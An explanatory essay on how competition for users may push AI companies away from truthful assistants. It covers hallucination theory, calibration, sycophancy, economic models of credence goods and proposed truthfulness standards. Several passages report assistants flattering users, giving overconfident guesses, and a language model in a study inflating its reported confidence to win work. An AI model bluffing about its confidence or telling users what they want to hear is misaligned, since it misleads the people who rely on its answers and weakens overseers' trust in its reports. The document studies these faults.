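# Competition for users and the incentives against truthful AI: what regulation and industry standards could change

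## What truthful AI and competition for engagement mean

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks that people give it in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini compete with it. People use these assistants to look up facts, write, and get advice about health, law and money. The companies that make them want people to keep coming back.

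The debate over truthful AI is about whether competition for users could give companies a commercial reason to build assistants that sound surer than they should. Sometimes "I don't know" is the best answer an assistant can give, but a user who cannot check answers may prefer a rival product that always supplies one. Some people who find this argument convincing want public standards of truthfulness, and others want the industry to change the tests it uses to rank its models. A third group does not want governments judging the accuracy of AI at all.

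### Why a language model produces fluent falsehoods

Every AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers build the model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to an enormous body of writing so that it gives high probability to similar text. In post-training, they adjust it to answer questions helpfully.

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model produces as if it were fact. Pretraining rewards a model for producing text that resembles ordinary writing, and a sentence with the wrong birthday for an obscure person resembles it as closely as a sentence with the right one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong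 because Kalai was born in the autumn.

Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. They proved that pretraining leads to some errors even when the training text contains no mistakes. The proof compares two tasks. One is generating true statements. The other is sorting a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false, into the right heaps. Anyone can turn a language model into a sorter by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off, so a model that generates well must also sort well. The result, leaving out some small corrections, is:

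error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

Spelling follows patterns, so models sort spelling mistakes easily and seldom make them. Birthdays follow none. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, sorting true claims about it from false ones is no better than tossing a coin. The sorter is wrong half the time, twice one half is one, and nearly every date the model produces will be wrong. (There are 364 wrong dates for each right one.)

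Kalai and colleagues also use the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how common such gaps are. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Einstein's birthday appears often, and large models seldom get it wrong. The estimate draws on Alan Turing's idea that when many items appear only once in a sample, many others are probably missing from it.

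None of this makes falsehoods inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it combined a fixed list of questions and answers with a calculator and responded "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be of little use to most people. Real assistants fall somewhere between it and the raw model, depending a good deal on what developers reward in post-training.

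Developers use human ratings at this stage. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. They also use ratings from other AI models and, where possible, automatic checks, such as running code to see if it works. Kalai and colleagues credit rating-based methods with reducing some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

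Ratings measure how much raters approve of an answer. Their approval should follow the truth fairly closely when they can check the answer, but when they can't, a polished wrong answer may be rated as highly as a correct one. Many of the industry's standard tests add to the problem because they never give a point for "I don't know" but might give one for a guess.

### Truthfulness, honesty, accuracy and calibration

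*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty, although the two mean much the same in everyday speech. A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it may "believe", while an honest system avoids asserting anything it does not believe. If a bird flies past and a system outputs "It's a plane", the statement is untruthful, but it is dishonest only if something inside the system represented the object as a bird.

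Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard, partly because an outsider can check a statement against the facts without first settling what it means for a program to believe something. They also worry that training that rewards both honesty and some useful falsehood could produce a system that believes the falsehood and so passes every honesty check. Their proposed rule covers only negligent falsehoods, which a system should have been able to avoid given what it could reasonably have known. They set aside a broader standard that would also forbid misleading people with true statements, because they consider it too vague to enforce.

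As Evans and colleagues acknowledge, a system that says nothing is perfectly truthful in this narrow sense. It therefore helps to distinguish accuracy, the share of questions a system answers correctly, from abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". If two assistants face the same hundred questions, one might answer them all and get 75 right and 25 wrong, while the other abstains on 20 and gets 72 right and 8 wrong. The first is slightly more accurate but states about three times as many falsehoods. It is the better choice for a pub quiz, but probably not for questions about drug doses.

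An AI system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives ten answers at 80% confidence and eight are correct, it looks well calibrated. Five correct answers would suggest overconfidence. Ten would suggest underconfidence, which is also a fault because users will discount answers they could have relied on. But ten answers are too few to be sure, since a perfectly calibrated system would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and five or fewer right about 3% of the time. Testers therefore need hundreds of answers at each level of confidence.

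A system can be well calibrated without knowing much. A weather forecaster in a town where it rains on three days in ten could announce a 30% chance of rain every morning, and over a year the forecasts would be well calibrated and nearly useless. A calibrated system can also make false claims. Those it makes with 80% confidence are wrong one time in five, although the stated confidence gives users fair warning.

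That warning has to reach the user in words, but what a model states can differ from its internal probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of its 2023 model GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct, but they matched less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues also cite research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answers were correct. These systems therefore seem to contain some of the information needed for an honest "I'm not sure". Whether the user gets it depends on training and product design, and commercial incentives can influence both.

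### Overconfidence and sycophancy

Complaints about untruthful assistants often treat two different faults as one. Overconfidence is guessing without saying so. Sycophancy is agreeing with, validating or flattering a user more than the evidence warrants.

*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes a Carnegie Mellon University experiment on the first of these faults. Researchers asked people and four language models to estimate their performance before and after tasks such as trivia questions and a drawing game like Pictionary. Both groups started out too confident, but only the people lowered their estimates afterwards. Google's Gemini, for example, predicted that it would identify about 10 sketches out of 20, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study, so the figures illustrate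 the fault but don't measure how overconfident assistants are in late 2026.

Nobody in that experiment pressed the models to agree with them. Sycophancy requires a user who has a view, or at least feelings about the outcome. For example, a user asks for the capital of Australia, gets the correct answer, Canberra, and objects that it is surely Sydney. The assistant then apologises and agrees. In other cases there is no fact to check, as when an assistant praises a weak business plan because its author is plainly proud of it.

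Overconfidence and sycophancy require different tests. To detect overconfidence, researchers compare a system's stated confidence with how often its answers are correct. To detect sycophancy, they ask the same question while varying the opinion the user expresses, and check whether the answer shifts to match. A system can have one fault without the other. An assistant that confidently contradicts its users on the basis of a bad guess is overconfident but not sycophantic, while one that hedges every sentence may still agree with any user who insists.

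Giving credit for "I don't know" on a factual test should discourage guessing, but it does little to reduce flattery. Similarly, a finding that users enjoy agreement doesn't show that they enjoy confident guesses. Training on human approval could plausibly encourage both faults, since raters may like a confident tone and may also like to hear that they are right, but evidence of one fault is only weak evidence of the other.

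### How assistants earn money

Engagement means how often, how long and how willingly people use a product. Companies measure it by return visits, time spent and approval ratings, such as the thumbs-up button under an answer. These measures can affect an AI system's truthfulness directly if developers use them in training. Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that a system trained to maximise clicks could produce falsehoods because they attract clicks, perhaps without its developers knowing. The effect can also be slower, if managers use these measures to choose which version of a product to release. The strength of the incentive to put engagement ahead of truthfulness depends on who pays for the product.

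OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue for the company: advertising, consumer subscriptions, sales to businesses, and usage-based fees from developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. According to the same post, more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

Advertising is the newest of the four. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in the United States for adults on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go subscription. The more expensive subscriptions have no ads. In January, Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gave their prices as $20 a month for Plus and $200 for Pro. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chooses each ad based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads.

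ChatGPT's advertising business reached an annualised revenue rate of $1 billion by the end of August. In early December the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualised rate projects revenue from a short period over a whole year, and the $3 billion figure followed the Cyber Monday shopping peak, so it may overstate what advertisers will spend in twelve months.

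Of the four sources, advertising depends most directly on engagement, because ads appear under answers and so can only be shown when people use the chatbot. Under OpenAI's terms, free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will not influence answers and that it will put user trust ahead of revenue. It also says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." These are the company's statements about itself, and the last one covers only time spent, which leaves open how much weight return visits and approval ratings carry.

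Anthropic, by contrast, keeps ads out of Claude. According to a summary by the technology news site Slashdot, the company reasoned that advertising would create incentives to optimise for engagement and time spent at the expense of usefulness. In its post *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic wrote that the most useful conversation might be a short one. It published the post shortly after OpenAI announced its plans for ads, so the post was partly a sales pitch, though that does not make the reasoning wrong.

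Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), an article on the prospectus for its stock market listing. The company's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. The prospectus lists fabricated outputs among the risks to the business, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

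A company without ads still has some incentive to seek engagement. A subscriber on a flat fee who asks twice as many questions pays nothing extra and costs more to serve, so the company has little reason to maximise hours of use. But it needs that subscriber to renew, and people renew products they like, so it still has an incentive to win users' approval. When developers pay by use, more use brings in more revenue, but they see the bill and have good reason to check what they got for the money.

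### Why many AI answers are credence goods

If buyers could easily tell good answers from bad ones, competing for their approval would do little harm, because accurate assistants would win it. Economists sort products by when the buyer can judge them. A shopper can judge a shirt's colour before paying, and a diner can judge a meal after eating it. Buyers of a credence good often cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are the standard example, because an owner whose car now runs may never learn whether it needed the new part.

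Many AI answers, like the car repair, are hard for users to check even afterwards. A person who asks whether two medicines are safe together, takes both and feels fine has learned very little about whether the answer was right. Someone who asks about a point of tenancy law may never test the answer in a dispute. Other errors are easier to notice. Users can see within seconds that code crashes, and they can tell that a recipe is bad when they eat the meal.

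Users also lack some of the cues they use to judge other people. Danny Oppenheimer, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, told Bittel that a furrowed brow or a slow reply shows when a person is unsure, and that AI offers fewer such cues. Errors are also harder to correct in private conversations. An expert who spots a mistake in a newspaper article can correct it for every reader, but an assistant writes a new answer for each user. Evans and colleagues foresaw systems that would give false answers to the people who know least about a subject and true ones to those who would notice. As assistants become more accurate, their remaining errors may be harder to catch because users have less reason to check. Evans and colleagues thought the falsehoods of GPT-3, a model from 2020, did little harm partly because it was wrong so often that most people knew not to trust it.

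Large business customers can judge an assistant's accuracy better than individual users can. A bank or a software firm can test an assistant on a thousand cases with known answers, count the errors, and switch to another provider if there are too many. Someone using the free tier of ChatGPT to ask about a rash can't run such a test.

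## The argument that competition punishes admitted uncertainty

Suppose the user with the rash describes it to two assistants. One names a condition and recommends a cream, and the other says it can't tell from a description. The user can see immediately which reply is more helpful, but not which is more accurate. If the first assistant guessed wrong, the user may find out only when the cream does nothing, or never find out because the rash clears up by itself and the user credits the cream. The cautious reply puts its company at a disadvantage immediately, because the user leaves without an answer and may open the rival's app next time.

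Over millions of conversations, an assistant that guesses gets more return visits, better ratings and more renewals than one that admits uncertainty, so managers who go by those measures will tend to favour guessing, perhaps without knowing it. A company that would prefer to sell the more cautious assistant has to consider how many users it can afford to lose. This can happen even if users dislike falsehoods and companies don't set out to deceive, as long as users can switch easily and errors emerge too late, or are too hard to notice, to affect their choice.

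The same pressure can affect what companies choose to improve. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which applies game theory to people's reliance on AI, argues that user growth gives companies an incentive to maximise signs of trustworthiness, such as fluency and a confident tone, rather than trustworthiness that outsiders could verify.

*Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025), an article for The Conversation by Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, responded to Kalai and colleagues. Xing predicted that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to 30% of questions, users accustomed to confident answers would soon leave. Xing also argued that it would be more expensive to run, because a system that abstains at the right moments has to estimate its own uncertainty, for instance by producing several answers and comparing them, and that takes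 more computation than producing one.

Xing conceded that the economics reverse in high-stakes business uses. A wrong answer there costs much more than the extra computation, so customers have good reason to pay for a system that declines to answer when it is too uncertain.

The 30% figure comes from a thought experiment, not a measurement, so the prediction about users needs other evidence. The point about computing costs is probably the weaker of the two. Comparing many answers takes a lot of computation, but the model's internal activity also carries some information about whether it is right, and using that may take less.

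### A worked example

An invented example shows how much a system's value to users depends on whether they check its answers. Of the same 100 questions, System A answers 70 correctly and abstains on the other 30. System B gives the same 70 correct answers and guesses at the rest, getting 6 right and 24 wrong. Each answer that a user accepts is worth 1 point to that user, and each "I don't know" is worth 0. If the user checks an answer and finds an error, the user loses that point and 4 more for the wasted work or the embarrassment.

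If users check a share c of the answers, A scores 70 whatever c is. B starts with 100 points, one for each answer, and loses 5 for each of the 24c errors that users catch:

B's score = 100 − (5 × 24c) = 100 − 120c

| Share of answers checked | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 100 |
| 10% | 70 | 88 |
| 25% | 70 | 70 |
| 50% | 70 | 40 |
| 100% | 70 | −20 |

B scores higher than A whenever users check fewer than 25% of its answers, but these are scores as users perceive them. If an uncaught error does as much harm as a caught one, but the user never connects the harm with the assistant, B's real score is −20 at every level of checking. Someone who checks one answer in ten would rate B at 88 and prefer it, while ending up 90 points worse off than with A.

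The 25% threshold depends on the numbers in the example. If users deducted 49 points for a caught error instead of 4, as they might in a hospital, B would win only if they checked fewer than 2.5% of answers, which illustrates Xing's concession. If users gave A 0.2 points for each "I don't know", because it saved them from acting on a bad answer, the threshold would fall to 20%.

Better guesses would instead let B win at higher checking rates. If half its guesses were right, B would win at checking rates up to 40%. If more than 80% were right, it would win even among users who checked everything, and rightly so, because the guesses would do more good than harm. The argument therefore applies only to bad guesses that users can't tell from good ones, and it gives no reason to want an assistant that abstains whenever it is less than certain.

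### How bad products drive out good ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gave economists their standard account of markets in which buyers can't judge quality. Its main example is used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. Only the owner knows whether a car is a lemon, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Buyers base that price on average quality, so it is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw as well.

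Akerlof showed that this can continue until no trade is left. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, that owners value a car at its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to buyers, so buyers won't pay 1. The same problem arises at any price p up to 2, because the average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer. Higher prices do no better, so no cars are sold. Akerlof therefore counted the loss of honest trade among the costs of dishonesty, along with the money that cheated buyers lose.

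A car buyer at least finds out about a lemon after a few months. Creane and Jeitschko (2012), in *Endogenous Entry in Markets with Unobserved Quality*, point out that much the same can happen with credence goods, whose quality the customer may never learn. One example is an accountant who applies only the most common tax deductions because it saves time and clients seldom notice. A few providers who cut corners this way can charge less than all the careful ones and drive them out of the market.

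AI assistants fit Akerlof's lemons theory only partly. The market has not collapsed, and while Akerlof's sellers have cars of fixed quality and can only sell or withdraw, an AI company can stay in the market and make its assistant answer more confidently. The theory applies better to who gains from good quality. Akerlof noted that where buyers judge by an average, the reward for a good product goes mostly to the sellers as a group. If people form one opinion of "AI" from all the assistants they have tried, a company whose assistant admits uncertainty also improves its rivals' reputation. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested the lemons theory on AI systems in an experiment, reported in *When Life Gives You AI*.

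Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, adapt the theory to companies that choose their own quality. Two companies each decide whether to offer a reliable model or a less reliable one. The reliable model is slower and costs more to build and run. Every user notices the delay, but only some can interpret evidence of reliability, such as an outside audit. The average advantage that users perceive in the reliable model is:

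(share of users who can interpret the evidence × value of reliability) − cost of the delay

If, for illustration, reliability were worth 10 points to each user and the delay took away 3, the reliable model would look better on average only if more than 30% of users could interpret the evidence. Zhang and colleagues identify conditions for what they call a quality trap, in which both companies offer the less reliable model although society would be better off if one of them did not. When reliability is cheaper to build, their model also produces markets with a premium reliable product alongside a cheaper, less reliable one, so hidden quality does not always eliminate reliability.

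### A game in which honest confidence does not last

The lemons theory concerns the quality of a whole product. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study the narrower question of whether an AI agent that knows its chance of success will report it truthfully.

In their game, a user has a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay a smaller fee to delegate it to the agent, which may fail. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a finished task is worth 10 to her, her effort subtracts 4 and the fee subtracts 1. Doing the task herself leaves her with 6. Delegating leaves her, on average, with 10 times the chance of success, minus 1, so she should delegate only when that chance is above 70%.

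For each task, the agent privately learns whether its chance of success is high or low, and then reports "high" or "low". Some agents always report honestly. Others are strategic and report whatever will bring in the most fees over time. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has, or how able it is. She learns whether a task succeeded only if she delegated it.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by the strategic agent is not an equilibrium of the two-period version of this game. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Their proof supposes that the user expects honesty from everyone, so she takes every "high" report to mean an easy task and attributes any failure to bad luck. The strategic agent can then gain by reporting "high" on a hard task, because it collects the fee and, if it fails, looks no worse than an honest agent that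 failed.

Concern for its reputation makes the agent bluff less often but does not make it honest. If the user trusts the agent so much that one failure won't put her off, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would lose it the next fee, the agent weighs that fee against the present one. With an 80% chance of failing a hard task, it bluffs every time if the present fee matters to it more than 80% as much as the next one. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. It never stops entirely, because the user would then blame failures on bad luck, and bluffing would no longer put the next fee at risk. These patient agents bluff more often when the user trusts them more.

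This result depends on several assumptions. The agent collects its fee whether or not it succeeds, and the user can punish it only by no longer delegating. Refunding the fee for failed tasks would probably not be enough to stop the agent from bluffing, since it would still earn the fee whenever it got lucky. It would also have to face a penalty for failing. Another assumption is that the user thinks only one task ahead. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that a user who looked further ahead would sometimes delegate just to learn about the agent, which would make it harder for the agent to hide its weaknesses.

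In the game, the user always learns whether a delegated task succeeded, while someone asking about a rash or a point of tenancy law may not learn whether the answer was right. Honest reporting therefore fails in the game even though the user gets better feedback than many real users do. But the game has no rival assistant, and the user's only alternative is to do the work herself. The result therefore shows how an interest in fees distorts reported confidence, not that competition makes the distortion worse.

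Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete, but also on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

They also gave the model real multiple-choice mathematics questions and had it estimate its own chances of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and about 19 points inside it. When it reported at least 90% confidence, its accuracy was 87% outside the game and 74% inside it, so the same stated confidence was a less reliable guide for the user.

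Using the bluffing rates from the first test, Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% comes from information that the reports no longer contain, which even a user who knew exactly how the agent bluffed could not recover.

These tests used mathematical rules to simulate users, and the researchers set the model's incentives. The tests show that a language model will inflate its confidence when it has an incentive to win the work, but they did not measure how often commercial assistants do so.

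### How checking changes the distortion

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, prove that in their model no method of checking answers by users makes truthful reporting a company's best policy, though checking does change the kind of distortion.

In this model, a company advertises how reliable its assistant is, perhaps based on mathematics tests. A user then asks about something else, such as her taxes, on which the assistant may be less reliable. She has told the assistant what answer she expects. The company decides in advance how the assistant will turn its best estimate into a reply, and the user knows this policy. The company wants her to believe that the assistant is as reliable on her subject as advertised, but it gets no direct reward for agreeing with her.

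If the user checks every answer with the same probability, such a company does best to exaggerate rather than flatter her, moving the reply further from her expectation than the evidence warrants. A reliable source relies on its evidence and can depart far from what people expect, while an unreliable one should stay closer to the prior view. Honest answers that all cluster around the user's expectation therefore show that the assistant is unreliable.

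Suppose the user expects a figure of 100 and the evidence points to 133. In Cheng and Reshidi's example, an assistant as good as advertised would put 97% of the weight on its evidence and answer about 132. The actual assistant's evidence deserves only 30% of the weight, so its honest answer is 110. By their formula, more checking by users reduces the exaggeration that is best for the company but never removes it. The company does best if the assistant answers 118 when users never check, 112 when they check a quarter of answers, and just under 111 when they check every one.

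Many people accept an answer that matches what they expected and look harder at one that surprises them. A check tends to hurt the less reliable assistant, even when it has been honest, because its answers are further from the truth on average. The company therefore gains by avoiding checks, which it can do by moving answers towards what the user already believes. If the chance of a check rises steeply enough with surprise, or if the advertised reliability is high enough, the company's best policy is sycophantic for at least some answers. In the illustration, where the chance of a check rises from zero for an expected answer towards a quarter for a very surprising one, the assistant shades about 85% of its estimates towards the user's view and exaggerates the rest.

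No pattern of checking makes truthful reporting the company's best policy, because a very small distortion benefits the company and does it almost no harm if a user catches it. To change that, checking would have to cancel the benefit exactly at every possible answer. It can't, because the further an answer is from what the user expects, the more strongly it suggests a reliable source, and this effect grows without limit, while the average damage from checking an honest answer is limited.

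The result depends on the gap between advertised and actual reliability. As the assistant's reliability on a subject approaches the advertised level, sycophancy disappears and the remaining exaggeration shrinks. By the same logic, a company that published accurate figures for each subject would have a smaller gap to hide.

The result also depends on the answers being estimates along a scale. Cheng and Reshidi contrast their model with an older one by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, in which a source names one of two possibilities and a simple wish to look reliable is enough to make it agree with the audience. More importantly for this debate, the assistant in Cheng and Reshidi's model always has to answer, so the model explains why a company might distort what its assistant says but leaves out the choice between guessing and saying "I don't know".

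### Checking, repeat use and reputation

When answers are easy to check, as with code that either runs or crashes, users can easily pass the 25% line in the worked example. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, studied a case where checking is hard. They gave 1,263 people an estimation task and an algorithm's advice, and found that participants could not verify the algorithm's quality. Explaining how the algorithm worked helped participants recognise its bias but made their decisions worse. Showing them the correct answer after each round improved their decisions. Users rarely get such feedback on medical or legal questions.

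Repeat business can give a company reason to check its answers if users notice errors and leave. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model companies that buy answers from language models, check them at their own expense and resell them. Users can't see how much checking a company does, but they notice every hallucination and leave when one occurs. Companies therefore check answers to protect their future income, and do no checking if future business has no value. They check more as the share of users with a lot to lose from errors rises. In one example, companies switch to a more expensive model with a lower hallucination rate once such users make up about a quarter of the market.

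This is the closest thing to a formal rebuttal of the argument, and it supports Xing's concession about high-stakes uses. But it rests on the assumption that users catch every error, and the argument is that for many consumer questions they don't. If users caught only one hallucination in ten, a company that skipped its checks would be much less likely to lose them.

Evidence from other credence goods suggests that reputation has little effect when buyers cannot judge quality even after purchase. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports an experiment in which 936 people played buyers and sellers in a market modelled on services such as car repair. Sellers knew what each buyer needed and could supply less. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before did little to improve the market. Letting them choose among competing sellers lowered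 prices and increased trade, but sellers still often provided too little. Making sellers liable for supplying enough had a large effect. Earlier experiments by Steffen Huck and colleagues, on goods whose quality buyers discover after purchase, found that both reputation and competition helped.

AI companies have more public reputations than those sellers did. Each buyer in the laboratory knew only about their own dealings with a seller, whereas journalists, researchers and business customers can test an assistant on thousands of questions and publish the results. A user who can't judge an individual answer may still hear that one assistant makes things up more often than another. How much this helps depends on whether the published tests penalise wrong guesses, and many of the industry's standard tests don't.

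Competition can improve hidden quality if users' impressions are a rough guide to it. Wolitzky (2026), in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, models sellers who charge a fixed price, much as several assistants are free or cost a flat monthly fee. Buyers get an imperfect impression of each product and choose the one that looks best, if it looks good enough. With more rivals, a seller that cuts quality is less likely to look best, so adding sellers raises either quality or the chance that buyers purchase at all. If impressions are too unreliable, nobody buys, however many sellers there are. Wolitzky assumes throughout that a better product is more likely to make a good impression. The opposite may be true when one assistant answers "I don't know" and its rival guesses with confidence.

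## The case for public truthfulness standards

A company that sells a more candid assistant risks losing users to rivals whose assistants are free to guess. Supporters of public standards want society to decide how truthful every assistant must be, through law or rules that the whole industry accepts, so that no company has to make that decision under pressure from competitors.

Evans and colleagues set out a detailed version of this idea in October 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They expected that people would eventually find widespread AI falsehoods unacceptable and that some kind of rules would follow. They hoped to work out good rules before anyone had to write them in a hurry.

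### Why AI could face stricter rules than people

Most human lies are legal. Laws against fraud, perjury and defamation cover some, and social disapproval discourages the rest. Evans and colleagues argue that AI should meet a higher standard, partly because these restraints work badly on software. An employee who lies to a customer may be personally liable, and so has a reason to be careful. Nobody can hold a program liable in that way, and a single program can tell millions of people falsehoods tailored to each of them.

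They also think that strict rules would burden society less when applied to AI. A law against everyday human lying would be intrusive, and most people would want to keep the right to tell a white lie. An AI system's freedom to lie seems less important, and heavy penalties for its falsehoods seem easier to accept. Regulators could also monitor AI statements more closely than conversations between people, and could automate part of the checking. The expense would depend on the subject, since software can easily check a sum but not advice about whether to leave a job.

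Intent causes the most trouble, because a court deciding whether a person lied usually asks what that person meant to do. Suppose an assistant oversells a skin cream because it was trained on users' ratings, which were higher when it sounded enthusiastic. Its developers may never have wanted it to exaggerate. Evans and colleagues describe such falsehoods as "selected for", meaning that the system produces them because they scored well on whatever measure was used to develop it. Under a rule that required proof of intent, a court might find nobody guilty.

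### How an assessor would judge negligence

Under a standard of negligent falsehood, an assessor asks whether AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise that a statement was unacceptably likely to be false, and does not need to establish intent.

Suppose an assistant tells a user that it is fine to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The assessor first settles what an ordinary reader would take the statement to mean, and then whether it is true. It is false, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The remaining question is whether the assistant should have known. Standard drug references carry the warning. The assessor also puts the statement to several comparable systems, which on average give it a 3% chance of being true. If the standard tolerates at most a 10% chance of error in a flat statement about medicines, this one is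 far over the limit, and the assessor finds it negligent. (The percentages are invented.)

Suppose the assistant approved a different pair of drugs in March, when every reference listed them as safe, and researchers discovered a dangerous interaction in June. The March statement was false but not negligent, though the same statement a year later probably would be. In a third case, the evidence is mixed and the comparable systems estimate a 60% chance that a pair is safe. A flat "yes" would break the 10% limit even if the drugs later turned out to be safe together, so an assessor who punished only falsehoods would miss reckless guesses that happened to be right. "The evidence is mixed, so ask a pharmacist" would be acceptable whether or not the drugs turned out to be safe together.

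The assessor never needs to know whether the user came to harm. Evans and colleagues considered a standard that would forbid only damaging falsehoods, but rejected it because tracing damage back to a statement is slow and expensive, and because some people never realise they have been deceived. The second reason is important for credence goods. For example, a user who applied the wrong cream to a rash that cleared up by itself would never file a complaint.

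The standard also becomes stricter over time, since better systems should recognise more falsehoods. But comparison with other systems can't be the only test. If every company trained its models on text containing the same popular mistake, the models would all miss it, and the mistake would look excusable. Assessors would also need outside references and human experts.

### Who would do the assessing

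Evans and colleagues divide the work between certification and adjudication. A certifier could test whether a system is reliably truthful before its release. An adjudicator would rule on particular statements the system made after release, once someone had challenged them.

A certifier and an adjudicator would each miss errors that the other might catch. A certifier can test only a sample of the questions users will ask, and a company may tune its system to that sample. An adjudicator sees real conversations, but mostly those in which a user noticed a problem. To find the unnoticed errors, it would have to sample conversations at random, which raises privacy concerns.

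Evans and colleagues leave open who would run these bodies. Large technology companies might set standards and pay for certifiers themselves, or a legislature might write the standards into law. In *AMA on Truthful AI*, their online question-and-answer session in October 2021, one of them said that regulation could plausibly be quite positive. But the respondent did not know enough to say exactly when it should apply, and wanted more groundwork first on how to build and recognise truthful systems.

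### A legal duty to avoid careless speech

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) of the Oxford Internet Institute go further and propose a new legal duty for companies that provide language models. They worry less about spectacular fabrications than about small, confidently stated errors that perhaps only an expert would notice.

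The term "careless speech" covers text that a model produces in response to a factual question, that an average user would reasonably take to be true, and that has at least one of several faults. The text may be wrong, lack vital context, present one school of thought as the only one, give no sign of uncertainty, or cite sources that don't support it. In December 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing was asked why Boris Johnson had been indicted. Johnson had not been indicted, but Bing described a political scandal and linked to a *Financial Times* story about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump, having mixed up the two men.

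Careless speech is a broader category than negligent falsehood. It includes technically correct answers that omit essential context and guesses stated without any hint of doubt. This breadth leaves more to judgement, and Wachter and colleagues accept that observers can reasonably disagree about whether a particular answer is careless.

They compare the harm to environmental damage. One slightly wrong answer about a historical event does no harm that a court could measure, but millions of such answers may gradually erode what a society knows, especially if developers train later models on them. The law deals better with acute harms such as injury or libel. Wachter and colleagues surveyed European Union law in 2024 and found only limited duties to tell the truth, mostly confined to particular sectors and professions.

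The most useful precedent Wachter and colleagues found was a German case about Google's autocomplete, the feature that suggests how to finish a search. The chairman of a food-supplement company sued because his name brought up "fraud" and "Scientology", neither of which had any basis in fact. He lost twice, but in 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice agreed that the suggestions had infringed his rights. Although the suggestions reflected what other people had typed and Google didn't claim they were accurate, the court found that users expect them to have some real connection with the search. Wachter and colleagues think courts could reason similarly about chatbots, which also give people answers they expect to rely on.

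Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the precedent is narrow. The chairman won because the suggestions damaged his reputation, and most careless speech doesn't damage anyone's reputation. Google had to act only after someone reported a problem, although it then had to prevent similar infringements. Such a duty would do little about errors that nobody reports, which is why they want new legislation. They expect the objection that legislation would interfere with companies' freedom to do business, and answer that European courts have allowed such interference for the public good. One ruling upheld a ban on describing alcoholic drinks as easily digestible in advertisements.

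The proposed duty mainly concerns how companies build and check their models. Providers would have to draw on a wide range of sources, report publicly on how they align their models with the facts, and consult local people on contentious subjects. According to the University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024), they would also have to disclose their training data and their models' limitations, explain how they fine-tune the models, and build fact-checking and confidence scores into the answers.

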